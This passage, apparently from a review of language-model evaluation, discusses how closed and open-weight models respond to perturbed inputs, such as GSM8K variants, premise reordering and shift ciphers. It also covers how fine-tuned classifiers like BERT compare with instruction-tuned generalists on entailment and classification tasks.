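Many of these tests start from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generated new versions of the problems, passed them through a filter with six levels of strictness, and compared each model's accuracy on the new and original versions.

| Model | Weights | Change with no filter | Change at a middle setting | Change at the strictest setting |
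|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Closed | −1.1% | −3.7% | −14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | −2.8% | −3.9% | −12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | −4.8% | −6.8% | −13.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | −1.4% | −3.8% | −12.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | −1.4% | −3.9% | −12.7% |

All the drops in the table are statistically significant except Grok 3's with no filter (p = 0.17). The closed and open models do not form separate groups. At the middle setting, all five lost just under 4% except Llama 3.1 405B, the oldest. At the strictest setting, all five lost between 12% and 14%, which may simply be because those versions are harder. If the models had been relying on memorised originals, we might expect the losses to vary more, since the developers used different training data.

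Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) had earlier run the best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 21 open-weight models and four from OpenAI. They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause irrelevant to the answer.

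| Model | Weights | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Closed | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Open | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
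| Llama 3 8B | Open | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

New numbers lowered scores more than new names did, and irrelevant clauses lowered them by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and the open Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

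Some of the added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful person might read the question the same way, so the test's ambiguous wording may explain part of the drop.

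The closed models' scores fell less than the open models' when the problems were changed, but no open model in the study had more than 27 billion parameters. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of being closed from the effect of being larger or more capable. They do show that two models with similar scores on one test may score differently on another. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 27B were about three points apart on the original problems and on those with new names and numbers, but 24 points apart when the problems had an irrelevant clause.

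### Statistical criticism of GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data. Critics questioned whether most of the models did any worse when only the names and numbers in the problems changed.

The dispute is over whether to treat o1-preview's score on the original 100 problems as exact. The model scored 96% on these and averaged 92.7% on the 50 new sets, a difference of 3.3 points. The scores on the new sets had a standard deviation of 1.82 points, so their average has a standard error of 1.82/√50, or about 0.26 points. If the 96% is exact, the difference is almost 13 standard errors, far too large to be chance. But a score of 96% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. Including that uncertainty reduces the difference to about 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant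 at the 5% level.

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov raised this objection in 2025. Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their test but acknowledged that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

Neither calculation accounts for the template that each new problem shares with an original one. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open-weight models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this left the change significant in only four of the eight. Part of the apparent sensitivity to rewriting was therefore probably trouble with harder arithmetic.

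With only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points can easily not be statistically significant, so the other 12 models may still have got slightly worse. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the closed models.

The 2024 claim is out of date as a judgement about ability. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. The essay still describes the science of how such models reason as far from settled.

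### Changing the order of premises and options

The order of premises does not affect what logically follows from them, but *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that reordering them in maths problems lowered the accuracy of every model tested, especially on long problems. The paper suggests two possible causes, left-to-right text generation and habits learned from the training data, but does not determine which is right.

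Later work found that changing the order of the premises can also help. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing their order made most of the tested models commit significantly fewer fallacies. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments that combine a general rule with a specific fact, such as "Birds fly. This animal doesn't fly. So it probably isn't a bird." Putting the specific fact first improved the answers of the closed GPT-4o and two small open models, Code Llama 13B and Mistral 7B. It worsened the answers of the closed GPT-4 Turbo, and one version of that model fell below chance. On another type of argument, the same change raised Code Llama's accuracy from 0% to about 80% and again lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

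In this experiment, GPT-4o reacted more like two small open models than like an earlier model from its own developer. An investigator who assumed that closed models behave alike would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. The similarity is only weak evidence that GPT-4o works like Mistral 7B, because reordering premises can only help, hurt or make no difference, so unrelated models will often react the same way.

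Testers can reorder the options of a multiple-choice question in much the same way. A model that always picks option A scores 100% if the right answer is always first and 0% if it is always last. Placing the right answer in each of the four positions equally often brings the score to 25%, which shows that the model is guessing. Testers must leave out questions with options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B", because moving these changes their meaning.

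### Changing wording and format

The effect of wording depends on the kind of question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) asked leading models to estimate probabilities and worded 60 of its questions in three ways. Every model solved the fully specified numerical problems almost exactly. Wording had larger effects on qualitative questions and on questions from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset. A study that used only the numerical problems could have made all the models look equally robust.

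*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far 16 models from seven companies could count reliably when the items were written in eleven different formats. Changing the format changed these limits but mostly preserved the models' ranking. When a tester compares a closed model with several open ones, the closed model's rank may therefore be more informative than its raw score.

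### Predicting errors from next-word training

These studies changed the questions first and looked for explanations afterwards. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the one thing outsiders know about how closed models are trained, which is that most of the training is next-word prediction (autoregression) on internet text. They predicted from this that models would do better when the answer, task and input are common than when they are rare, even if the right answer doesn't depend on probability.

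Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". We decode it by moving each letter back 13 places, and the procedure is the same whether the result is a common sentence or nonsense.

For a system that predicts text, though, decoding means finding the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

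$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a possible answer, and the second is how common that answer is in general. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. If a model is slightly unsure of the cipher, the first factor is above zero for some wrong answers, and how common those answers are can then affect the model's output.

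In one test, the right answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose a model gives the first factor a value of 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", but "changed" is 20 times as likely to appear in such a sentence. The ratio of the products is then 0.9 to 2, so the model gives the wrong word a probability of 69%, even though the cipher strongly favours the right one.

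Rare tasks and rare inputs should make this problem worse, because the model has trained on them less and its estimate of the first factor is noisier. McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter least, since neural networks can often generalise to new inputs of a familiar kind.

The test of the effect of answer probability used 100 sentences from a news site. Some of the words were replaced with unlikely but grammatical ones, and the words were then shuffled to make the least probable set. GPT-4's results fit all three predictions.

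| What varied | Task | Accuracy when common | Accuracy when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Input | Encode in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translate into Pig Latin or a rare variant of it | 42% | 23% |

The clearest evidence on the effect of task frequency comes from testing GPT-4 on shift ciphers with all 25 possible shifts. In a large collection of web pages, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. People use 1 as a simple example, Julius Caesar used 3, and forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other.

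*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, published by McCoy, Yao and colleagues in October 2024, added the closed Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 and the open-weight Llama 3 70B to the two models covered in the paper's first version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five models were better at putting words in alphabetical order than in reverse order, and at forming acronyms from first letters than from second letters. Gemini 1.0 failed at shift ciphers altogether, and the other four models did best at a shift of 13. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, while Llama 3 could decode hardly any.

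### Why a prediction is stronger than a list of failures

A list of failures can fit many explanations. GPT-4's failure at rot-12, taken alone, could mean that it can't handle letters, follow rules or count to 12, but none of these explains why it succeeds at rot-13, which is equally complex. McCoy and colleagues predicted which of two equally complex tasks would be harder, so the results could have contradicted their theory. They also published the theory before testing Llama 3, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0, so they could not have adjusted it to fit those models.

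The argument also requires no access to weights, only a rough estimate of which texts and tasks are common. McCoy and colleagues got theirs from public web data and from GPT-2, an old open-weight model. Using these in place of the closed models' real training data probably made the predictions less precise.

The result does not show how the models decode. McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, whether or not it was trained to predict the next word. In the 2023 paper, they also say they are not claiming that models calculate the two factors in Bayes' rule. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of study as computational-level analysis, which concerns the problem a system has to solve rather than the steps it takes.

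### Follow-ups with step-by-step reasoning

Models in the original experiments had to give the answer directly. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B to decode one letter at a time and write down each step. The test strings had seven letters and ranged from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

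All three models did better when the answer was a common word. Their accuracy generally fell as the shift grew towards 12, jumped at 13 and rose again towards 25. The rise towards 25 makes sense if a model can decode a shift of 25 by moving each letter one place forward instead of 25 back. With rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable.

GPT-4's written steps did not fully determine its answers. With a shift of 4 and common words, the steps were wrong in 74 of 100 cases, but the final answer was still right in 34 of these. With nonsense strings, the steps were wrong in 79 cases, and the final answer was right in only one of these. GPT-4 seems to have corrected its spelling towards real words, which helps only when the answer is a real word.

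OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason before it answers, still showed these effects, though it did much better than earlier models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1-preview's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Differences between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared because the model got nearly everything right, but they returned on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the letter "i".

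The number of hidden reasoning tokens also revealed differences that accuracy did not. o1-preview formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the second task. Token counts are therefore useful for testing newer closed models, which may get every such puzzle right.

Newer evidence on answer probability comes from other languages. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) gave models scrambled versions of fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and asked for the original. The models restored 30.2% of the most frequent expressions and 9.9% of the least frequent. The gap appeared in every language, from 36.8% against 14.7% in simplified Chinese to 10.8% against 2.4% in Korean. Frequency still mattered after the study controlled for how the words had been scrambled.

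### Making the comparison fair

A difference between a closed and an open model is informative only if the tester treats them alike. Giving both the same prompt is not enough, because they may do very different amounts of reasoning. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), models from December 2023 usually answered a plain logic question with just "True" or "False". Models from 2024 generated about 100 times as many tokens for the same kind of prompt.

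Reasoning can change the result completely. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models five letter-counting problems. Overall accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with it set to high. On one problem, GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers out of 100 to all 100, while two Claude models were always correct in both settings. On other tasks, reasoning makes little difference. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* ran its counting test on 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in the counting limit was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. A tester therefore has to measure the effect of reasoning on each task.

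Matching the reasoning allowance is difficult because providers offer different controls. In *MathConstraint* (2026), most models with an adjustable effort level ran at the maximum, Claude Opus 4.7 had a budget of 8,000 thinking tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no set budget, and some models had no reasoning setting. Two models with the same nominal effort may also use very different numbers of tokens. *Latent Coherence* partly addressed this by comparing token counts at different effort levels to confirm that each provider's setting had an effect. A tester can go further and compare models at similar token counts.

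Sampling is easier to match if the tester adapts the open model to the closed one. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the most likely next token from every model except the o1 models, whose API did not allow it. Many current closed models also have a fixed temperature. The tester can run the open model at the same temperature and repeat each prompt on both models to correct for random changes.

Tools should be off unless the test is about tools. A model that can run Python can decode a shift cipher in a few lines, and McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could run Python did much better on their tasks. They also recorded the exact version of every model, such as gpt-4-0613. This matters because they had found in 2023 that GPT-4 was much better at reversing lists in the chat app than through the API.

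Finally, the comparison needs open models of several sizes. McCoy and colleagues tried Llama 2 and the small open model OLMo, but both scored 0% on most tasks. A model that gets everything wrong cannot do worse on rare answers, so a tester with only these two open models might have concluded that only closed models are sensitive to probability. Llama 3.1 405B, which could do the task, showed the same sensitivity as GPT-4. The best comparison uses an open model about as accurate as the closed one on the unchanged questions, and some stronger and weaker ones.

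### What a matching profile supports

If a closed and an open model respond similarly to many different changes, a tester can use one to predict the other's behaviour. Someone who had seen only Llama 3.1 405B's results on shift ciphers could have predicted that GPT-4 would do better at a shift of 13 than at 12, and better with "shrines" than with "xcbrouw". The tester can run thousands of such experiments cheaply on an open model, then check the most important predictions on the closed one.

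The predictions are reliable only for inputs like those already tested. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 27B responded similarly to new names and numbers, but that similarity would not have helped predict how GPT-4o mini would handle irrelevant clauses.

Matching behaviour is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. In the GSM-Symbolic results, the open models Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 lost 11.6 and 11.5 points when the names and numbers changed. Długosz and colleagues then varied the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2 still did significantly worse on the new problems when the examples used reworded English, but not when it could write Python code and leave the arithmetic to the computer, so its main difficulty was probably calculating with larger numbers. Mistral's drop was no longer significant in any of the new formats, even the one that only reworded the solutions,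 so it may have depended on the familiar wording of the original examples.

Other models in the study seemed to have different problems. Gemma 2B did better when the examples first listed the known quantities, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of them. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer in the new formats. Długosz and colleagues call these explanations hypotheses, which researchers would have to check by examining the networks.

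## Task-specific fine-tuned models and instruction-tuned generalists

Much of the research on how language models respond to changed inputs used small open-weight models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned for one task. If those findings also held for closed generalists, outsiders could learn a lot about them by studying models that anyone can run on an ordinary computer and whose weights anyone can inspect. But the two kinds of model learn tasks differently, so the same test can measure different things in each.

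### One test item, two systems

Many of the comparisons use textual entailment. A model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or is neutral. Here is a pair from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019):

- Premise: The doctors visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctors.

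The premise does not entail the hypothesis, since the lawyer may never have returned the visit.

To fine-tune BERT for this task, a researcher adds a final layer with three outputs, one per label, and trains the model on labelled pairs. MNLI, a common training set, has 392,702 pairs. BERT then processes both sentences together and computes a logit for each label. If the logits are 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, the softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and BERT wrongly outputs "entailment". It needs no instructions, because the training examples defined the labels, and it can output only those three.

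A generalist is given the two sentences with an instruction, such as to say whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It might write, "No, it was the doctors who made the visit." A program then has to turn this into a label. "No" rules out entailment, but it could mean either neutral or contradiction. People find this distinction difficult too, so McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen merged the two labels into "non-entailment". BERT was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of how MNLI's annotators made the distinction. The generalist has only the prompt to go on, unless its training data happened to include MNLI.

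### Early comparisons with ChatGPT

*Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with four fine-tuned models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. ChatGPT averaged 78.7, about the same as the smaller version of BERT (79.2) and well below the larger version of RoBERTa (87.8). The fine-tuned models had been trained on each task's full training set, while ChatGPT was given only a prompt.

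The paper concludes that ChatGPT beat all the fine-tuned models on entailment "by a large margin", but its tests used only 25 examples per label. On one of MNLI's two test sets, ChatGPT scored 89.3% and RoBERTa 88.0%, a difference of one question out of 75. On the other, ChatGPT scored 81.3%, the lowest of the five models. On RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, it led by two questions out of 50.

ChatGPT did worst at recognising when two sentences are not paraphrases, getting 44% correct. In the failures that Zhong and colleagues show, it treated two sentences as equivalent even though they gave different amounts for a rise or fall. When the prompt included five worked examples with reasoning, ChatGPT's GLUE average rose to 86.2, so most of its disadvantage came from how the researchers had prompted it.

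In *ChatGPT*, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison, with 25 tasks and over 38,000 prompts. ChatGPT scored below the best specialised model on every task, averaging 56.5% against 73.7%. The gap was small on RTE (88.1% against 92.1%) and large on tasks about emotion. Five of the 25 tasks were versions of one dataset with 28 emotion labels, which lowered ChatGPT's average considerably. Without the eight emotion tasks, the averages were 69.7% and 80.0%.

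Kocoń and colleagues had to clean up some of ChatGPT's answers by hand to turn them into labels: 15% of those about aggressive comments and 35% of those about unhealthy conversations. They left out answers that fitted no label, which may have slightly raised ChatGPT's scores.

They also thought ChatGPT had very probably been trained on most of the datasets, and its scores tended to be closer to the specialised models' scores on those. Such exposure can make a generalist look better than it would on new data, but it was not the only influence. On an unpublished Polish emotion dataset, which ChatGPT could not have seen, it scored 53.2% against the specialised model's 68.0%. That gap was smaller than the one on the public dataset with 28 emotions, where the scores were 25.6% and 52.8%.

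### Prompts that ask a different question

Bucher and Martini (2024) reported much larger gaps on four political science tasks in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*.

| Task | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of news about the US economy | 92% | 87% | 86% | 73% |
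| Tweets for or against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court | 94% | 58% | 61% | 50% |
| Anger in German political texts | 89% | 20% | 15% | 71% |
| Parties' opposition to the EU, in three grades | 92% | 38% | 26% | 83% |

Bucher and Martini concluded that generalists perform adequately on common tasks but not on specialised ones. Their prompts and scores suggest other explanations for the results in the last three rows.

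The prompt for the tweets referred to the stance "towards the given text" and did not mention Kavanaugh. A tweet that attacks Kavanaugh's opponents is negative in tone but supports the nomination, so a model that was not given the subject could easily choose the wrong label.

The scores for anger are too low to be a simple failure. There were only two labels, so a model that called every text angry would have scored 29%, and one that called none angry would have scored 71%. Claude 3 Opus scored 15%, below both. Reversing all its answers would give 85%, close to the best fine-tuned model. Claude could evidently tell most of the angry texts from the others, so the labels were most likely swapped somewhere in the scoring.

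On the EU task, the human coders put texts that criticised EU policies or demanded reform in the middle grade, which held 83% of the texts. The prompt's labels were "Neutral towards Leave demands", "Pro-Leave demands" and "Very Pro-Leave demands". A party that wants to reform the EU without leaving it belongs in the middle grade under the coders' rules, but a model following the prompt could reasonably label it neutral.

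In the remaining case, economic news, the prompt was clear and the fine-tuned model led by five points. Fine-tuning usually achieved most of its benefit with only 200 to 500 labelled examples.

Prompt wording still affects how newer models perform. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to say whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue, and answered "yes" for 304 of 308. Its accuracy was 53.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored above 87%. The study attributes GPT-5.4's result to the prompt format rather than a limit on its ability.

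### Results with newer models

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned BERT-family models with two generalists, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores below are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels. Claude scored higher than GPT-4o on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Training examples | Best fine-tuned model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cost per million texts, fine-tuned | Cost per million texts, generalists |
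|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12 to $33 | $843 to $2,120 |
| SST-2 (short film comments) | 2 | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5 to $8 | $192 to $600 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6 to $10 | $276 to $1,272 |
| DBPedia (types of thing) | 14 | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7 to $11 | $463 to $2,702 |

The costs cover running the models but not labelling data or training the classifiers, so the generalist may be cheaper overall for someone with only a few thousand texts to classify.

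Fine-tuned models have a clearer lead when the labels follow specialised rules. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), models sorted 2,000 violent events into nine categories. The best commercial generalist, Gemini Flash, got 65.9% right, and the weakest of three fine-tuned models got 72.9%. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used five labels to test reasoning about policy changes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than the open-weight Qwen3-32B. Adding examples to the prompt helped modestly, while fine-tuning on experts' labels produced a large gain.

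Generalists did best in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026). GPT-5.2 scored 77.3 on one argument dataset and 91.9 on another, while BERT scored 57.7 and 85.3. But the BERT results date from 2018, so they do not show how well a current fine-tuned model would do.

Fine-tuned models get their advantage from labelled examples, not from their small size. In *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy* (2025), a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo graded answers to one question with 93.7% accuracy, while the newer GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, reached 77.0%. *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025) fine-tuned 25 models on a single task, and GPT-4 scored highest, with an F1 of 96.4%.

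Researchers who have few labelled examples can do well with a generalist. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that fine-tuned RoBERTa was the most consistently precise model, but recommends combining several prompted models when data are scarce. A more capable generalist might narrow the remaining gaps, but it would have access to the rules a team of annotators followed only if the prompt explained them or its training data included the team's work.

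### Shortcuts in the training data

Fine-tuned models also learn accidental patterns in the annotators' work. For the entailment dataset SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In one example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock.

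| Label | Hypothesis | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Leaves out details such as gender |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Adds a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Adds "not" |

A model can often guess the label from these patterns without reading the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it was right 67% of the time, about twice the rate for guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tried the same on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, their model did better than always choosing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

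Explanations are much harder than labels to guess from the hypothesis alone. In *e-SNLI* (2018), a model given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

A generalist that has not trained on SNLI has no particular reason to connect "not" with contradiction, but it can rely on what it has learned about the world instead of the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) replaced each premise with a random one, so that it no longer entailed the hypothesis. Models still answered "entailment" more often when they classified the hypothesis as true based on their training text. For example, a model might answer that "The gardener painted the fence" entails "Paris is in France". BERT can also neglect the premise, but it does so because of how annotators wrote the hypotheses. A tester who checked a generalist only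 for SNLI's patterns would therefore miss its reliance on training text.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied another shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Training on MNLI encourages this, because 2,158 of its examples fit the rule and only 261 break it. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's own test set but 0% on HANS pairs in which the subject and object change places. People also made mistakes on HANS, but about equally often on both labels, so they were probably not using the rule.

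To find the cause, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data and retrained BERT. It then did very well on HANS, so the earlier failure probably came more from the original data than from the network's design. But BERT did not always generalise to kinds of sentence left out of the new examples.

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) tested generalists on HANS. Among pairs where the premise did not entail the hypothesis, GPT-4 was right 92% to 94% of the time, depending on the set-up, when the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise. It scored 46% to 48% when the hypothesis was an unbroken string of words from the premise, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced". It scored 35% to 49% when the hypothesis was a complete clause from the premise, as in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The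 actor slept". One could have predicted from BERT's results that GPT-4 would have some trouble with word overlap, but not which sentences would cause it.

In one set-up with rearranged words, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 16% on entailed pairs and 5% on non-entailed ones. Always giving the same label would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other, and random guessing would score about 50% on both, so the scoring program probably could not parse most of the answers as labels.

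### Shuffled words

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested whether entailment models use word order. They shuffled the words of each premise and hypothesis in 100 ways and checked whether the model still gave the right label. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, labelled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly. For 98.7% of the pairs, it labelled at least one shuffled version correctly.

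The second number is less remarkable than it sounds, because random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. A more useful result is that when RoBERTa had labelled the original correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly, with high confidence. That is about twice the rate expected from guessing. A model that ignored word order completely would have given every shuffled version the same label as the original, so RoBERTa made some use of order.

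Sinha and colleagues had two experts label 200 shuffled pairs, all chosen because RoBERTa had labelled them correctly. The experts got 58% and 38% right, while RoBERTa's score was 100% by design. Sinha and colleagues took this gap as evidence that the models do not process language as people do, but the way they selected the pairs exaggerates it. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024), Pham and colleagues found that shuffling affected models more on some tasks than on others, and that RTE was among the more sensitive ones.

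Generalists can also tolerate shuffled words, though the closest tests use other tasks. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), models answered questions that required combining two given facts, and shuffling the words of both facts barely affected their answers. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models a written chain of reasoning for a competition maths problem and asked for the answer. The models kept between 62% and 90% of their performance when the words of the chain were shuffled. When random words replaced the originals, the models did no better than with no reasoning.

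A generalist that keeps its answer after the words are shuffled may be ignoring word order, or it may first be working out the original sentence. GPT-4 showed a related ability in *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), where it restored sentences almost perfectly after the letters inside every word were scrambled. A tester therefore cannot conclude from an unchanged answer that a closed model neglects grammar. Sentence pairs like the one about the doctors and the lawyer are more informative, because both sentences make sense and differ only in word order.

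### Probabilities after post-training

Researchers often study a fine-tuned classifier through the probabilities it assigns to its labels. The leading closed APIs mostly withhold these probabilities, and Valdes Gonzalez points out that the likelihood measures APIs do return are not comparable across providers or versions.

Post-training (instruction tuning and other training after pretraining) also changes the probabilities a model gives its answers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) measured the model's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4. Customers could use only the post-trained version, so a researcher who took its probabilities as its chance of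 being right would have been misled.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for models trained on human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the confidence level stated in the answer was usually better calibrated than the model's token probabilities. A tester can also use this method when an API returns only text, but the stated number is itself generated text and may change with the wording of the question.

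Some properties of a model change little in post-training. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, the base version of the open-weight OLMo 3.1 32B scored 78.3% with shuffled reasoning, and the instruction-tuned version scored 77.7%. Researchers with both versions of an open model can check which of its properties come from pretraining.

### Choosing an open stand-in

An open-weight model is a good stand-in for a closed generalist if it is similar in scale, went through similar stages of training, and receives its input in the same way.

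Some weaknesses fade as models grow. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that larger models rely less on word overlap. Very small instruction-tuned models can be too weak to be useful. In *BTZSC* (2026), which tested models on classification tasks without task-specific training, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 had an average F1 of 0.28, while the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo reached 0.67. These effects of scale, and the uncertain size of closed models, are reasons to compare closed models with open models of several sizes.

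The stand-in also needs instruction tuning and, if the closed model reasons before it answers, reasoning training. To match the interface, the tester should use the same program to extract labels from both models' text, even though the open model could supply exact probabilities.

Small fine-tuned models meet none of these conditions, but researchers can retrain them cheaply. Sinha and colleagues retrained RoBERTa to make low-confidence predictions on shuffled sentences. This cut the share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle from 98% to 33% without reducing accuracy on normal sentences. RoBERTa's tolerance of shuffling was therefore not an unavoidable result of its architecture. Outsiders cannot run such an experiment on GPT-6 Astra, and few could afford to repeat the full training of an open model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

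Small models are also good for developing tests. HANS targets weaknesses that researchers expected in models trained on MNLI, and it later revealed different weaknesses in GPT-4. If the closed service is a classifier, as the sentiment services in the CheckList study may have been, a fine-tuned model could be the closest match available.

The case against using task-specific fine-tuned models is that their failure rates poorly predict a generalist's. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects would have predicted GPT-4's performance very badly. Such figures vary even among BERT models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), copies that differed only in random details of their fine-tuning scored between 5% and 55% on one part of HANS. A classifier also cannot show how a model responds to instructions, when it refuses, or how step-by-step reasoning changes its answers.

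A weakness found in a fine-tuned BERT model is worth testing for in a large open generalist before attributing it to a closed one. If the open model doesn't have the weakness, it probably came from BERT's fine-tuning data. If the open model does have it, researchers can look for the cause in that model's weights and use the API to check whether the closed model makes the same errors.

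## Same answers from different mechanisms

A closed and an open model that make the same errors may still work in different ways. Outsiders cannot check this for GPT-6 Astra, but researchers can test whether similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms by comparing networks that behave alike and whose internals they can inspect.

### One hundred copies of BERT

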